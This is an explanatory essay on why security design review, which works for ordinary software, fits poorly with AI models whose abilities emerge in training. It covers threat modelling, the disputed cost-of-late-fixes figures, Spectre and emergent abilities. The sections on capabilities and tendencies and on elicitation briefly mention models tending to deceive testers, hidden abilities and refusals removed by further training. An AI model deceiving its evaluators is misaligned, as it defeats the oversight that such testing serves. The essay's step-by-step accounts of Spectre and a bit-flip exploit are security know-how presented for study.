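# Security review at the design stage and the assessment of AI capabilities that appear only with training

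## Background: design review in software and the training of language models

Design review is the examination of a system's planned structure for security flaws before it is built. Software companies do this routinely, reasoning that many weaknesses are already visible in a plan and are easier to fix at that stage. This reasoning applies poorly to large AI models. Developers choose a model's data, architecture and amount of computation, but its abilities, including any dangerous ones, form during training, and no document lists them beforehand. A company or government that wants to catch a dangerous ability early has to decide when to look, and if it looks too early, the ability will not exist yet.

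### The stages of software development

Engineers divide software development into stages, which together form the software development life cycle. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the cycle broadly as any "formal or informal methodology for designing, creating, and maintaining software". Some teams go through the stages once, in order, and others repeat them every few weeks, but the stages vary little. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which all its development teams must follow, has five: requirements, design, implementation (writing the code), verification (testing it) and release. Each has mandatory checks and approvals. Staff training comes before the five stages, and response to security problems comes after them.

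The requirements for a payroll program might be that employees can read their own payslips and that only the payroll office can change a salary. In the design stage, engineers decide on the parts (a database, a website, a login service) and on which part can send commands to which. If the plan lets the website write directly to the salary table, a reviewer can see that on the diagram, ask why, and remove the connection before a programmer has written any code. If the company finds the flaw only after release, it has to rewrite working code and may also have to account for salaries that were changed without permission.

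Security engineers use "shift-left" for the doctrine that security work belongs as early as possible in development. The term refers to a project chart, on which the stages run from left to right. *Shift-Left Testing* (Smith, 2001) used it more narrowly, for a closer joining of testing and development, which Smith thought could cut staff and equipment needs, sometimes tenfold. Booth and colleagues claim that the earlier a team deals with security, the less effort it needs to reach the same level of protection. How well measurements support this claim is a separate question.

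The doctrine assumes that designers decide what a system can do, a premise software engineers seldom need to state. Booth and colleagues advise designers to work out which risks the software will face, minimize the functions that run with high privileges, and avoid undocumented commands. A qualified person who took no part in the design, or an automated process, then checks the result. A coding error or a mistaken assumption about whom to trust can still let an attacker do things nobody intended, and Booth and colleagues count both as vulnerabilities. But reviewers can identify these as faults by reference to the plan, and ordinary software, such as a payroll program, does not gain new abilities when its owner gives it more data.

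NIST also has a supplement for AI, SP 800-218A. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, it adds practices and tasks specific to developing AI models and is still organized around the software development life cycle. Whether the premise behind that life cycle also holds for AI models depends on how a model is made.

### From training plan to released model

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simple and poorly understood process of training a predictor on a very large body of data, though from afar AI can look like earlier software, a collection of techniques each aimed at a particular capability.

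The developer settles the training plan in advance: the data, the architecture (how the artificial neural network is laid out), the objective, the amount of computation and the later training stages. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer's software gives the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula called the loss scores how well those probabilities matched the text that followed. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how each weight affected the score, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the real text more probable. This cycle repeats across all the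 data. No step refers specifically to chemistry or programming, but a model that has learned some chemistry will be better at predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook.

The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. This includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. At release, the developer makes the model available to users, usually inside a "harness", software that gives it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code.

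How much each stage contributes to a model's ability matters a good deal for early review. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. If this account were complete, pretraining would largely set the limit on what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the reinforcement-learning stage in stronger terms, as the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

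The evidence suggests that post-training accounts for a large share of recent gains in capability. OpenAI has published a score for the pretraining of its successive models, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. Nearly all of the company's progress in between must have come from post-training and from the shift to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the effect for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models of equal pretraining quality, scores on a general index of capability still rose about half as fast as for the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure transfers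 to the closed models of the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that capabilities improved faster from around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning. However, developers were also using more computation for each answer in the same months, so the timing alone cannot separate the causes, and one of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration.

### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

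Pretraining does have one great convenience for anyone who wants to look ahead: a single number tracks it. Raschka explains the number with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm. If the probability was 0.5, the cost is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If it was 0.9, the cost is only 0.11, and a model that had been certain would pay nothing. Do this for every token in a text and average the results, and you have the pretraining loss:

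loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. A two-token text with the two probabilities above has a loss of 0.40. Lower is better. The same quantity goes by the names cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity; perplexity proper is e raised to the loss. A model that gives every correct token probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, which is to say it is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words. Greene uses logarithms to base 2, so that the same token costs exactly one bit.

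Loss figures depend on the text the developer tests on and on how the model's software splits text into tokens, so figures from different model families are hard to compare, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. Greene avoids the tokenization problem by counting bits per byte of raw text. On news articles from 2026, published a year after the weights of the models compared, a model with 0.6 billion weights used 0.80 bits per byte, one with 4 billion used 0.66, and one with 14 billion used 0.60. The ordinary compression program gzip used 3.03.

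Larger models predict better, then, and the gains shrink as the models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that pattern. It can relate loss, or a test score, to the computation, data or model size that went into training. For loss and computation a common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation in the training run, and L(C) is the loss the run should reach. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks. Suppose, with invented figures, that E is 1.5, α is 0.05, and a small run reaches a loss of 2.50. Ten times the computation multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which brings the loss to 2.39. A hundred times the computation brings the loss to 2.29, and a thousand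 times brings it to 2.21.

On logarithmic scales the formula becomes a straight line, log(L − E) = log A − α·log C. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the line and predict the loss of a far larger run before paying for it. This loss measures average predictive skill across a whole body of text. But some particular abilities have seemed to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, a change that extrapolation did not predict. Researchers call these emergent capabilities and disagree about how real the jumps are.

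Laws that single out AI models by the scale of their training rely on the same regularity. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that planned rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that more pretraining would make AI more capable, and warned that this approach might be reaching its limits. The warning looks fair for the period up to then, given OpenAI's flat scores, but it is now out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses OpenAI had published for its base models on code from its own codebase, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the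 curve is an artefact of measurement.

Raw computation is a poor measure for comparing training runs from different years, because methods improve. If a new technique needs only one unit of computation to reach a loss that used to take three, a run using it counts as three times its actual size. Effective compute is training computation with this adjustment. In the formula, 3C replaces C and the constants stay the same. The adjustment can be large. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a staff member at the evaluation organisation METR, speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks efficiency gains make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The adjustment is also an estimate, because it depends on the older method and the measure of performance chosen as the baseline.

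### What a model can do and what it tends to do

People have to test a model to find out whether it can help to build a weapon, because its loss does not measure this. They can start months before the final model exists by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save regularly during training. Developers also use checkpoints to resume a run after a hardware failure. Testers have to allow for the incomplete training, since a model halfway through pretraining may well respond to a question with more questions, as though it were completing an exam paper.

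Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, using careful prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an adversarial version, in which outside auditors run an extra training pass to draw out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. Elicitation matters because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A high score is much less ambiguous, provided the answers had not leaked into the training data.

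Test results have consequences when they show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be that the model can give a person without scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Someone then has to design tests for that ability and decide which scores would count as crossing the threshold.

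Thresholds of this sort concern what a model can do, which is different from what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a working attack on a bank's computers but refuse whenever a user asks for one. Post-training produces this tendency to refuse, and someone who holds the weights can often train it away while the ability remains. A model may also tend to deceive its testers but lack the ability to succeed. Reviewers of AI models therefore need evidence about both abilities and tendencies. Conventional software rarely requires the distinction, since a payroll program that can change a salary will do so whenever an authorised person gives the command.

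### Four moments for review

Someone can review a model at four points in its development, which can be laid out from left to right as in the software chart.

| | Before training | During training | After training | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | The training plan; earlier and smaller models | Checkpoints; the record of loss so far | The finished model | The model in use, with its users and harnesses |
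| What reviewers can examine | The plan, forecasts, security arrangements | Partial abilities; departures from the forecast | Abilities and tendencies, with full elicitation | Incidents, misuse, unforeseen uses |
| Nearest software stage | Requirements and design | Writing the code | Testing | Response |

At the first moment, the typical instrument is a planned-run review, a decision on whether a training run may start and on what conditions. At the third, it is a post-training assessment, which tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and tendencies before anyone uses or releases it. The boundary between the second and third moments is not always clear, because a developer may post-train the same base model several times and use early versions internally.

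Reviewers know more at later moments but have fewer options. By the third moment, the developer has spent the money and the weights exist, so a thief can steal them and the company's own staff can run them, even if the public never does. The decision not to create the model can be made only at the first moment, and a developer can change course before spending the full amount only at the first two. In software, this would be reason enough to review early, because the design already shows most of what the program will do. A training plan does not show most of what a model will do, and a checkpoint shows only part of it. This leaves open what review at the first two moments can achieve.

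## How security design review works and what evidence supports it

Reviewers of a software design work from documents, since the program does not exist yet. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from a software security non-profit, lists the usual ones as architecture diagrams, descriptions of how data moves between the parts, and a classification of the data. Reviewers also need the security requirements to check the design against. From these they produce a threat model, a written account of who might cause harm through the system, how, and what would stop them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describes the activity as "analyzing representations of a system". Diagrams and descriptions are enough for this analysis as long as the finished system behaves as they show.

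### A password-reset service under review

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises a review around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Shostack, a consultant who used to work on threat modelling at Microsoft, wants the wording plain enough for everyone from the chief executive to the interns. Suppose the team is planning a password-reset service for an online shop, and the plan has four steps:

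1. A customer who has forgotten a password types an email address into the website.
2. The reset service generates a long random code, stores it beside the customer's account and puts it into a link.
3. The mail service sends the link to the customer's address.
4. Whoever opens the link can choose a new password, and the website then logs that person in.

The reviewers settle what the team is working on by drawing the website, the reset service, the mail service and the account database, with arrows for the data that passes between them. They then mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands cross between parts with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and the company's own network. Tufts' *Overview of Threat Modeling* explains that calls across such a boundary often need a check on who is making them and whether that person is allowed to. The reset link crosses a trust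 boundary twice, once going out to a mailbox the company does not control and once coming back from whatever browser opens it. When it comes back, the only check in the plan is whether the code in the link matches a stored code.

The service treats anyone who opens the reset link as the owner of the account, so the reviewers ask who else might have the link. A customer might forward the email to a relative for help. A shared computer might keep the link in its browsing history, and an employee of the mail provider might be able to read it. Under the plan, links also never expire, so one from last March still opens the account today. Anyone who gets the link can take over the account, even if the ordinary login page asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone, because the reset route bypasses that page.

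The reviewers could find the gap without unusual skill, by applying a principle published in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The principle covers recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and a password reset is a form of recovery.

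The team now has to decide how to respond to the risk. Shostack lists four options: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The team could mitigate this risk by making each link expire after fifteen minutes and work only once, and by asking for the phone code as well. It could eliminate the risk by dropping self-service resets, or transfer it by letting customers log in through an outside company. Someone may suggest that customers upload a photo of an identity card. Shostack uses ID pictures as an example of something a team may decide against, because the company would then have to protect data it never uses again. He counts such a decision as a useful result of the review.

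Some risk will remain, because a thief who controls a customer's mailbox can request a fresh link and open it within the fifteen minutes, and not every customer has registered a phone. If the requirements do not allow this, the design has failed. According to myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces NIST's framework for secure development, the designer corrects the failure or, if the design cannot meet the requirement, the team changes the design or its response to the risk. Reviewers then record their findings in the specification, the issue tracker or the threat model. For the reset service, the record would contain the flaw, the new rules for links, the remaining risk and the name of the manager who accepted it. The team can later judge its work by checking that programmers closed those issues and by comparing the threat model with the results of simulated attacks and real incidents.

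### Design flaws and coding bugs

The flaw in the reset service could be found without code because it was in the plan, whose fourth step referred to "whoever opens the link". A programmer who followed the plan perfectly would have built the same flaw into the service in any programming language.

A design reviewer cannot catch a coding bug, because the bug does not exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan. For example, the revised plan might say that links expire after fifteen minutes. If the programmer stores the limit as 900 seconds but another part of the program treats the number as minutes, the links will last for fifteen hours. The plan is still sound, so someone has to read or test the code to find the mistake.

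*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) makes the distinction more exact. Dullien treats a program as an imitation, run on a general-purpose computer, of an abstract machine that the developers had in mind, with a set of states and permitted moves between them. A bug has occurred when the computer enters a state that corresponds to nothing in the intended machine. Dullien argues that nobody can define a flaw without some idea of what the bug-free version would have been. In these terms, a design flaw is a fault in the intended machine itself, so the customer can lose the account even when every state and move is as planned.

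Both kinds of fault can stay hidden for a long time because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, ordinary users do not try to get in by improper routes. They concluded that people had to inspect protection mechanisms directly, reading software line by line, and that this was feasible only if the design was small and simple. They also called security "a negative kind of requirement". To show that a system prevents all unauthorized use, its designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat, so a design review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the system is secure.

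### From design principles to government policy

Complete mediation was one of eight principles in the 1975 paper. The others were to keep the mechanism small, refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it, avoid relying on the secrecy of the design, require two keys where feasible, give each program the fewest privileges it needs, share as little machinery as possible between users, and make protection easy to use. Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as warnings, not absolute rules. If part of a design violated one, they wanted it reviewed carefully to make sure the trouble was accounted for or unimportant. Their argument was about security rather than money. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and that testers had broken into every general-purpose system they had tried to penetrate.

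The economic argument came from Barry Boehm, a software engineer who reported in 1976 that problems became more expensive to fix the longer they stayed in a project. Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) plotted this as a curve that rises steeply from requirements through design, coding and testing to operation. Textbooks and conference talks have reproduced the curve ever since.

When Larry Smith coined "shift-left testing" in 2001, Smith wrote that early fixes were already well known to be cheap, but offered no data. Smith's article is a persuasive anecdote from one engineer about one project, and it involves security mainly because the project was a new login system for a version of Unix. Smith joined the team while it was still writing the specification, and made a one-line request for the program to log certain messages so that an automatic test could check whether the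 new code was really running. Adding the messages later would have been hard. Smith also ran tests on the developers' own machines when they were idle, and says this cut the testing department's hardware needs by at least 75% for most versions.

Security specialists adopted the phrase and the picture of the line, and governments eventually adopted the doctrine. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a campaign for software that is "secure by design". CISA's *Secure by Design* asks manufacturers to apply its principles in the design phase, to reduce the number of exploitable flaws before a product reaches the market. CISA published an update in October 2023, jointly with 13 other governments. According to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023), the update extended the principles to AI systems and models, with the caveat that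 some recommendations might need changes there. Companies can sign a voluntary pledge, which started with 68 signatories and later had more than 250, by CISA's count.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

People who promote early review still often say that a flaw costs a hundred times more to fix after release than during design. A study by Secure Code Warrior, which trains programmers in security, attributed a range of 30 to 100 times to NIST, according to CyberScoop.

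CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee looked for the source of the figure while studying what discourages companies from secure design, and found that some of its own long-held beliefs about security had no empirical support. Many articles attribute the figure to the "IBM Systems Science Institute". According to the committee's *Secure By Design* (2024), this appears to have been an internal IBM programme that has not existed since the 1980s, and there is no evidence that it was an official research body. Other articles cite a 1988 statement by Boehm, but it is unclear which costs the estimate included, and programmers work differently now. The committee noted that most people still accept that early discovery saves money. It asked for new studies to test this, and suggested that CISA might drop the economic argument if they found no measurable effect.

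Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) had already come to a similar view in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, which traced the academic literature and found that nearly every citation for the effect led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. The book drew on large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, the era of punch cards, and its underlying data are not available. Five later sources also used project data or surveys, with mixed results. One of them, a 2004 report on NASA projects, tabulated nine "studies" supporting the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

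Some less famous figures are much smaller. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. Boehm had also found that the cost of fixing defects rose less steeply in small projects. By contrast, participants from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times more to fix after delivery, but they did not supply the data.

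### The test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in newer records from 171 commercial projects, dated 2006 to 2014, which included banking systems, websites, medical devices and design tools. The teams all followed the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute, where two of the four researchers worked. Developers using this method log their working time to the minute and record the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed. The whole database held 47,376 defect logs.

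The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the total time a team spent on a task, such as an inspection or a test, by the number of defects the task removed. They then compared the times for defects that originated in the same stage but were removed earlier or later. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at the 99% level and not trivially small.

The median times, in minutes per defect, were as follows. A dash means that there were too few cases.

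| Stage of origin | Review in the same stage | Code inspection | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 13 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 9 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

A design defect that survived until the users' acceptance test took 14 minutes to fix instead of 11. The largest ratio in the table, about 2.5 for requirements defects at integration testing, was not statistically significant because fix times vary so widely. The only statistically significant comparison in the study was for defects from the planning stage, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, where programmers test small pieces of code, and 8 minutes in a review of the requirements. The pattern was much the same for the slowest tenth of cases. For requirements defects, the threshold of that tenth rose from 42 minutes at the first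 review to 126 at system testing.

These numbers are consistent with a moderate rise, perhaps a doubling or tripling for mistakes in the requirements, but not with a hundredfold rise during development in projects of this kind. As Menzies and colleagues acknowledge, their method should if anything have exaggerated the time spent on defects found late, since it counts the whole length of a test toward the defects found, even when a long test turns up only two.

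The study's records stop before the software goes into use, which is a serious gap for security. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep growth in costs even before delivery, up to fortyfold by acceptance testing in one version of Boehm's chart and a hundredfold for large projects in another, so a curve of that shape should have shown up in their data. This is a good answer to Boehm's curve, but the study still has no data on costs once attackers have access to the program. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days. The researchers did not separate severe defects from minor ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

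### What defenders of early review reply

The curve may have been flat because early review had already caught the mistakes that would have been expensive. The teams in the study reviewed their own work with checklists and then inspected each other's, and they removed 44% of defects before coding began. Boehm made the same argument about a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, where costs rose only slowly, and credited the developers' early effort to remove risks in the architecture. Menzies and colleagues agree that modern methods and tools may have reduced the rise in costs. But their data include no comparison group of teams that skipped early review, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Another weakness is that it lets either result count in favour of early review, since a steep curve would show that review is needed and a flat one would show that it works.

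A better reply is that averages over thousands of small defects hide the few decisions that the rest of the system depends on. Shostack gives the example of software that other software relies on. If a team changes a file format or the commands its program accepts, everyone who built on the old version has to change too, and the costs spread. Shostack adds that a team which finds a risk late has fewer choices left and tends to argue about priorities. Menzies and colleagues also allow for decisions that are hard to reverse. In their example of an aircraft carrier, a bad decision about the basic design may be too expensive to undo, while the builders can revise the software for the lifts or radar displays much more freely.

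For security flaws, the time a programmer spends on the repair is probably the wrong thing to measure. A programmer could add an expiry time to the reset links in an afternoon, either before release or a year later, but the delay lets strangers take over accounts in the meantime. Published reports estimate what security breaches cost, but the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee points out that the best-known ones have no figures for flaws that a company found and fixed in time, so no one can calculate the saving. The company may not even notice a saving. Target remained among the ten largest retailers in the United States after the 2013 theft of 40 million payment-card records, and the software firm SolarWinds had over 300,000 customers both before and after the attack of 2020. Part of the harm falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its development budget.

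The case for early design review is therefore sound for some decisions but unproven as a general rule about costs. It rests on a team's greater freedom to change its work before others depend on it, and on the harm a flaw does while it is undetected. These reasons do not establish how many times more a flaw costs to fix later.

### Programs that compute things nobody designed

Design review also assumes that the plan determines what the program can do, which is not quite true even of ordinary software. Attackers can often send a program carefully chosen inputs that make it perform computations no one planned. Security researchers call this finding a "weird machine" inside the program, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk.

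Dullien's account of intended machines explains how this happens. The computer that runs a program has vastly more states than the intended machine. Most of them have no meaning in the intended design, and Dullien calls these weird states. If a coding bug or a hardware fault puts the computer into one, the program usually keeps running and applies its normal operations to data they weren't written for. Each new input from the attacker selects the next operation, so the attacker is in effect writing a program in an accidental instruction set.

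Dullien demonstrates it on a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. Anyone who sends a password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The numbers have 32 bits, so an attacker who has received n answers should have found a particular secret with a probability of at most

n / 2³²

which is no better than guessing. Dullien wrote the server in two ways. One keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from the start. The other is more efficient and keeps them in a chain, in which each record holds a password, a secret and a pointer to the next record. Dullien then gave the attacker an extraordinary power, to flip any one bit of the server's stored memory at any moment.

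An attacker can defeat the chain by flipping one bit. The attacker stores some pairs, waits until the victim has stored one too, and flips a bit so that a pointer is off by one position. The server then reads everything after that point one position off. It treats one of the attacker's own secrets as a password, so the attacker sends that number. The server returns a meaningless value and clears what it treats as a finished record, which overwrites the victim's password with 12, a value the attacker can predict. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret. Every step after the flipped bit uses the server's normal operations.

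Dullien proved that the same ability to flip a bit gains the attacker almost nothing against the plain table. An attacker without that ability could achieve the same result with at most 10,000 extra messages. But both servers carry out the same plan, so a reviewer who had only the description of the server would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

Weird machines usually start from a mistake somewhere. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers made public in January 2018, did not need one in the program under attack. Modern processors save time by guessing. When a program reaches a check and the processor is still waiting for a value from memory, it guesses the outcome and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it throws away the results and returns to where it was. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, show how to steal data from the discarded work. Their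 main example is a program with a perfectly good safety check:

if (x < array1_size) y = array2[array1[x] * 256];

The check makes sure that the position x lies inside the first list, array1, before the program reads from it. The attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker calls the program many times with valid values of x, so that the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker sends an x far outside the list, chosen so that array1[x] is a secret byte k somewhere else in memory. The size of the list is not at hand, so the processor guesses that the check will succeed.
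3. Running ahead, the processor reads k and then fetches position k × 256 of array2. This puts that position into the cache, a small and fast store for recently used data.
4. The processor discovers its error and discards y. It does not restore the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible positions. The fast one gives away k.

By repeating this, the attacker can read the victim's memory byte by byte. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the attack on Intel and AMD processors and on several ARM-based ones, and estimated that billions of devices had vulnerable processors. The guessing and the clean-up both worked as designed. Engineers had assumed that discarded work could not affect security because it did not change the program's official results. Repairs were difficult because the obvious remedy, turning off the guessing, would make processors much slower.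 Five years later, *Penetrating Shields* (2023) still described many attacks of this type.

A reviewer relying on the published description of the processor would have been right to approve the program. Only reviewers of the processor itself might have caught Spectre. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that any mechanism users share is a possible path for information between them, and a cache is one such mechanism. Kocher and colleagues blame Spectre on the industry's long focus on speed.

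### The conditions for early review

Despite these exceptions, reviewing a design early is still worthwhile for payroll programs, reset services, and the ordinary software around an AI model. This depends on three conditions, each of which holds only approximately.

Design review requires that a system's behaviour follow from its specification. The reviewers of the reset service could predict an account takeover because the plan determined who could change a password. Weird machines are a limited exception. An attacker generally needs a bug or a fault to get the program into a weird state, and engineers can repair the bug because they have a plan to compare the program with.

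Reviewers must also be able to examine the parts separately. People cannot understand a large system all at once, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small. Shostack has each team analyse the part it is working on, such as the app or the server behind it, and accepts that some threats can be seen only by looking at the whole system. Spectre was such a threat. The program was safe if the processor behaved as programmers believed, and the processor gave correct results for every program, but running the program on that processor leaked information.

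Finally, reviewers must be able to trace a flaw to a decision, so that someone can decide differently. In the reset service, the flaw came from deciding that a link alone is enough. Developers routinely trace defects this way, and the records that Menzies and colleagues used name the stage where each defect originated. Even Spectre could be traced to two decisions, which were to let the processor run ahead on a guess and not to undo the resulting changes to the cache afterwards. Kocher and colleagues could therefore direct their main recommendation to the writers of processor specifications, who they said should state what a processor may and may not reveal about the work it does.

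## Why a training plan does not settle what a model can do

A training plan is a complete set of instructions for making a model. In a strict sense it determines the result, because anyone who repeated the run with the same data in the same order, the same random starting weights and the same hardware would get very nearly the same model. But a developer has to carry out the instructions to learn the result in any detail. The reviewers of the password-reset service could read four steps and see that they allowed an account takeover. To predict the result of a training plan in the same way, they would have to do the arithmetic of the whole run, which amounts to training the model.

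### The three conditions when abilities are learned

Design review works if behaviour follows from the specification, if reviewers can examine the parts separately, and if they can trace a flaw to a decision. A pretraining plan does not meet the first condition, because it specifies only next-token prediction on a given body of text. If the text contains discussions of crashing code, understanding why code crashes will help the model predict them, but the plan neither requires that understanding nor rules it out. Pachocki draws this contrast between designing a capability from scratch and harnessing what a predictor has already learned.

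Reviewers also cannot use Dullien's test for a bug, which is a departure from the machine that the developers intended. If a model learns to break into computers while learning to predict text and solve programming problems, the training has gone as planned, and there is no intended machine for the new ability to depart from. The plan for post-training is more specific because it lists tasks that a reviewer can read, but developers choose those tasks hoping that the model will get better at many things that are not on the list.

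A model also fails to meet the condition about separate parts. A reviewer of the payroll program can look up every line that writes to the salary table. In a model, each weight contributes to a great many predictions, about recipes as well as code, and none is labelled. Researchers can work out some of what the weights represent, but the results can be surprising. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an example from the company's study of the model's internals. When the researchers strongly amplified internal patterns associated with rule-breaking actions, this often suppressed the actions. The researchers think the patterns also carry a negative connotation, which at high strength sets off something like guilt or refusal. Someone who expected strong amplification to produce more rule-breaking would often have been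 wrong. The method also requires the model's weights, so it cannot help someone who has only the training plan.

Developers can sometimes trace an ability to a decision, but usually only at a very general level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes interviews with the staff behind the model's overall improvement. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to particular advances by human researchers, and it keeps the details of those advances secret. Those decisions made the model better at a wide range of tasks, so a reviewer who objected to one resulting ability could not reverse them without giving up the rest. The shop, by contrast, could add an expiry time to its reset links without losing anything else.

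### A dispute about sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which seemed not to grow steadily with the size of a model. The finding suggested that nobody could predict everything a large model would do by extrapolating from small ones. If abilities did grow steadily, reviewers could manage without a specification, because they could expect a new model to do somewhat more of what last year's model did.

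Two objections followed, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes both before presenting its own results. One was that size is the wrong variable. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights, beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. LLaMA-13B's developers used less computation to train it, but they used more text and filtered it better.

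The other objection, from Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, was that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose that a task has a ten-token answer, that a grader accepts it only if every token is right, and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(whole answer right) = p¹⁰

The model gets 11% of whole answers right at a per-token accuracy of 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 60% at 0.95. The table also includes weaker and stronger models, and a task with a hundred-token answer.

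| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers right | Hundred-token answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | practically none |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | practically none |
| 0.80 | 11% | practically none |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

A researcher who tested models with per-token accuracies of 0.5 and 0.7 on fifty questions would probably see zero or one correct answer from the first and one or two from the second. The researcher might well report that neither could do the task, even though per-token accuracy had improved a great deal. One more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points to the score for whole answers at 0.5, but about six points at 0.95. On this view, the underlying skill improves smoothly and all-or-nothing grading makes the improvement look sudden.

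Pretraining loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that token, so the probability of producing a whole answer is e raised to minus the total loss on its tokens. Raising the per-token probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.95 roughly halves the loss per token each time, from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05.

Du and colleagues tested both objections by training more than thirty models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. All the models had the same architecture and split text into tokens the same way. They compared each model's loss with its scores on twelve tests. For their three main models, they repeated this comparison about every 43 billion tokens during training.

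Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size, which supports the complaint that size was the wrong variable. On eight of the tests, such as reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, a Chinese examination test called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems in English, and the same set translated into Chinese. On these four, all three main models performed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Twenty-eight smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, finished near chance on all four. A researcher who had only those smaller models would have seen almost no sign that the ability would appear.

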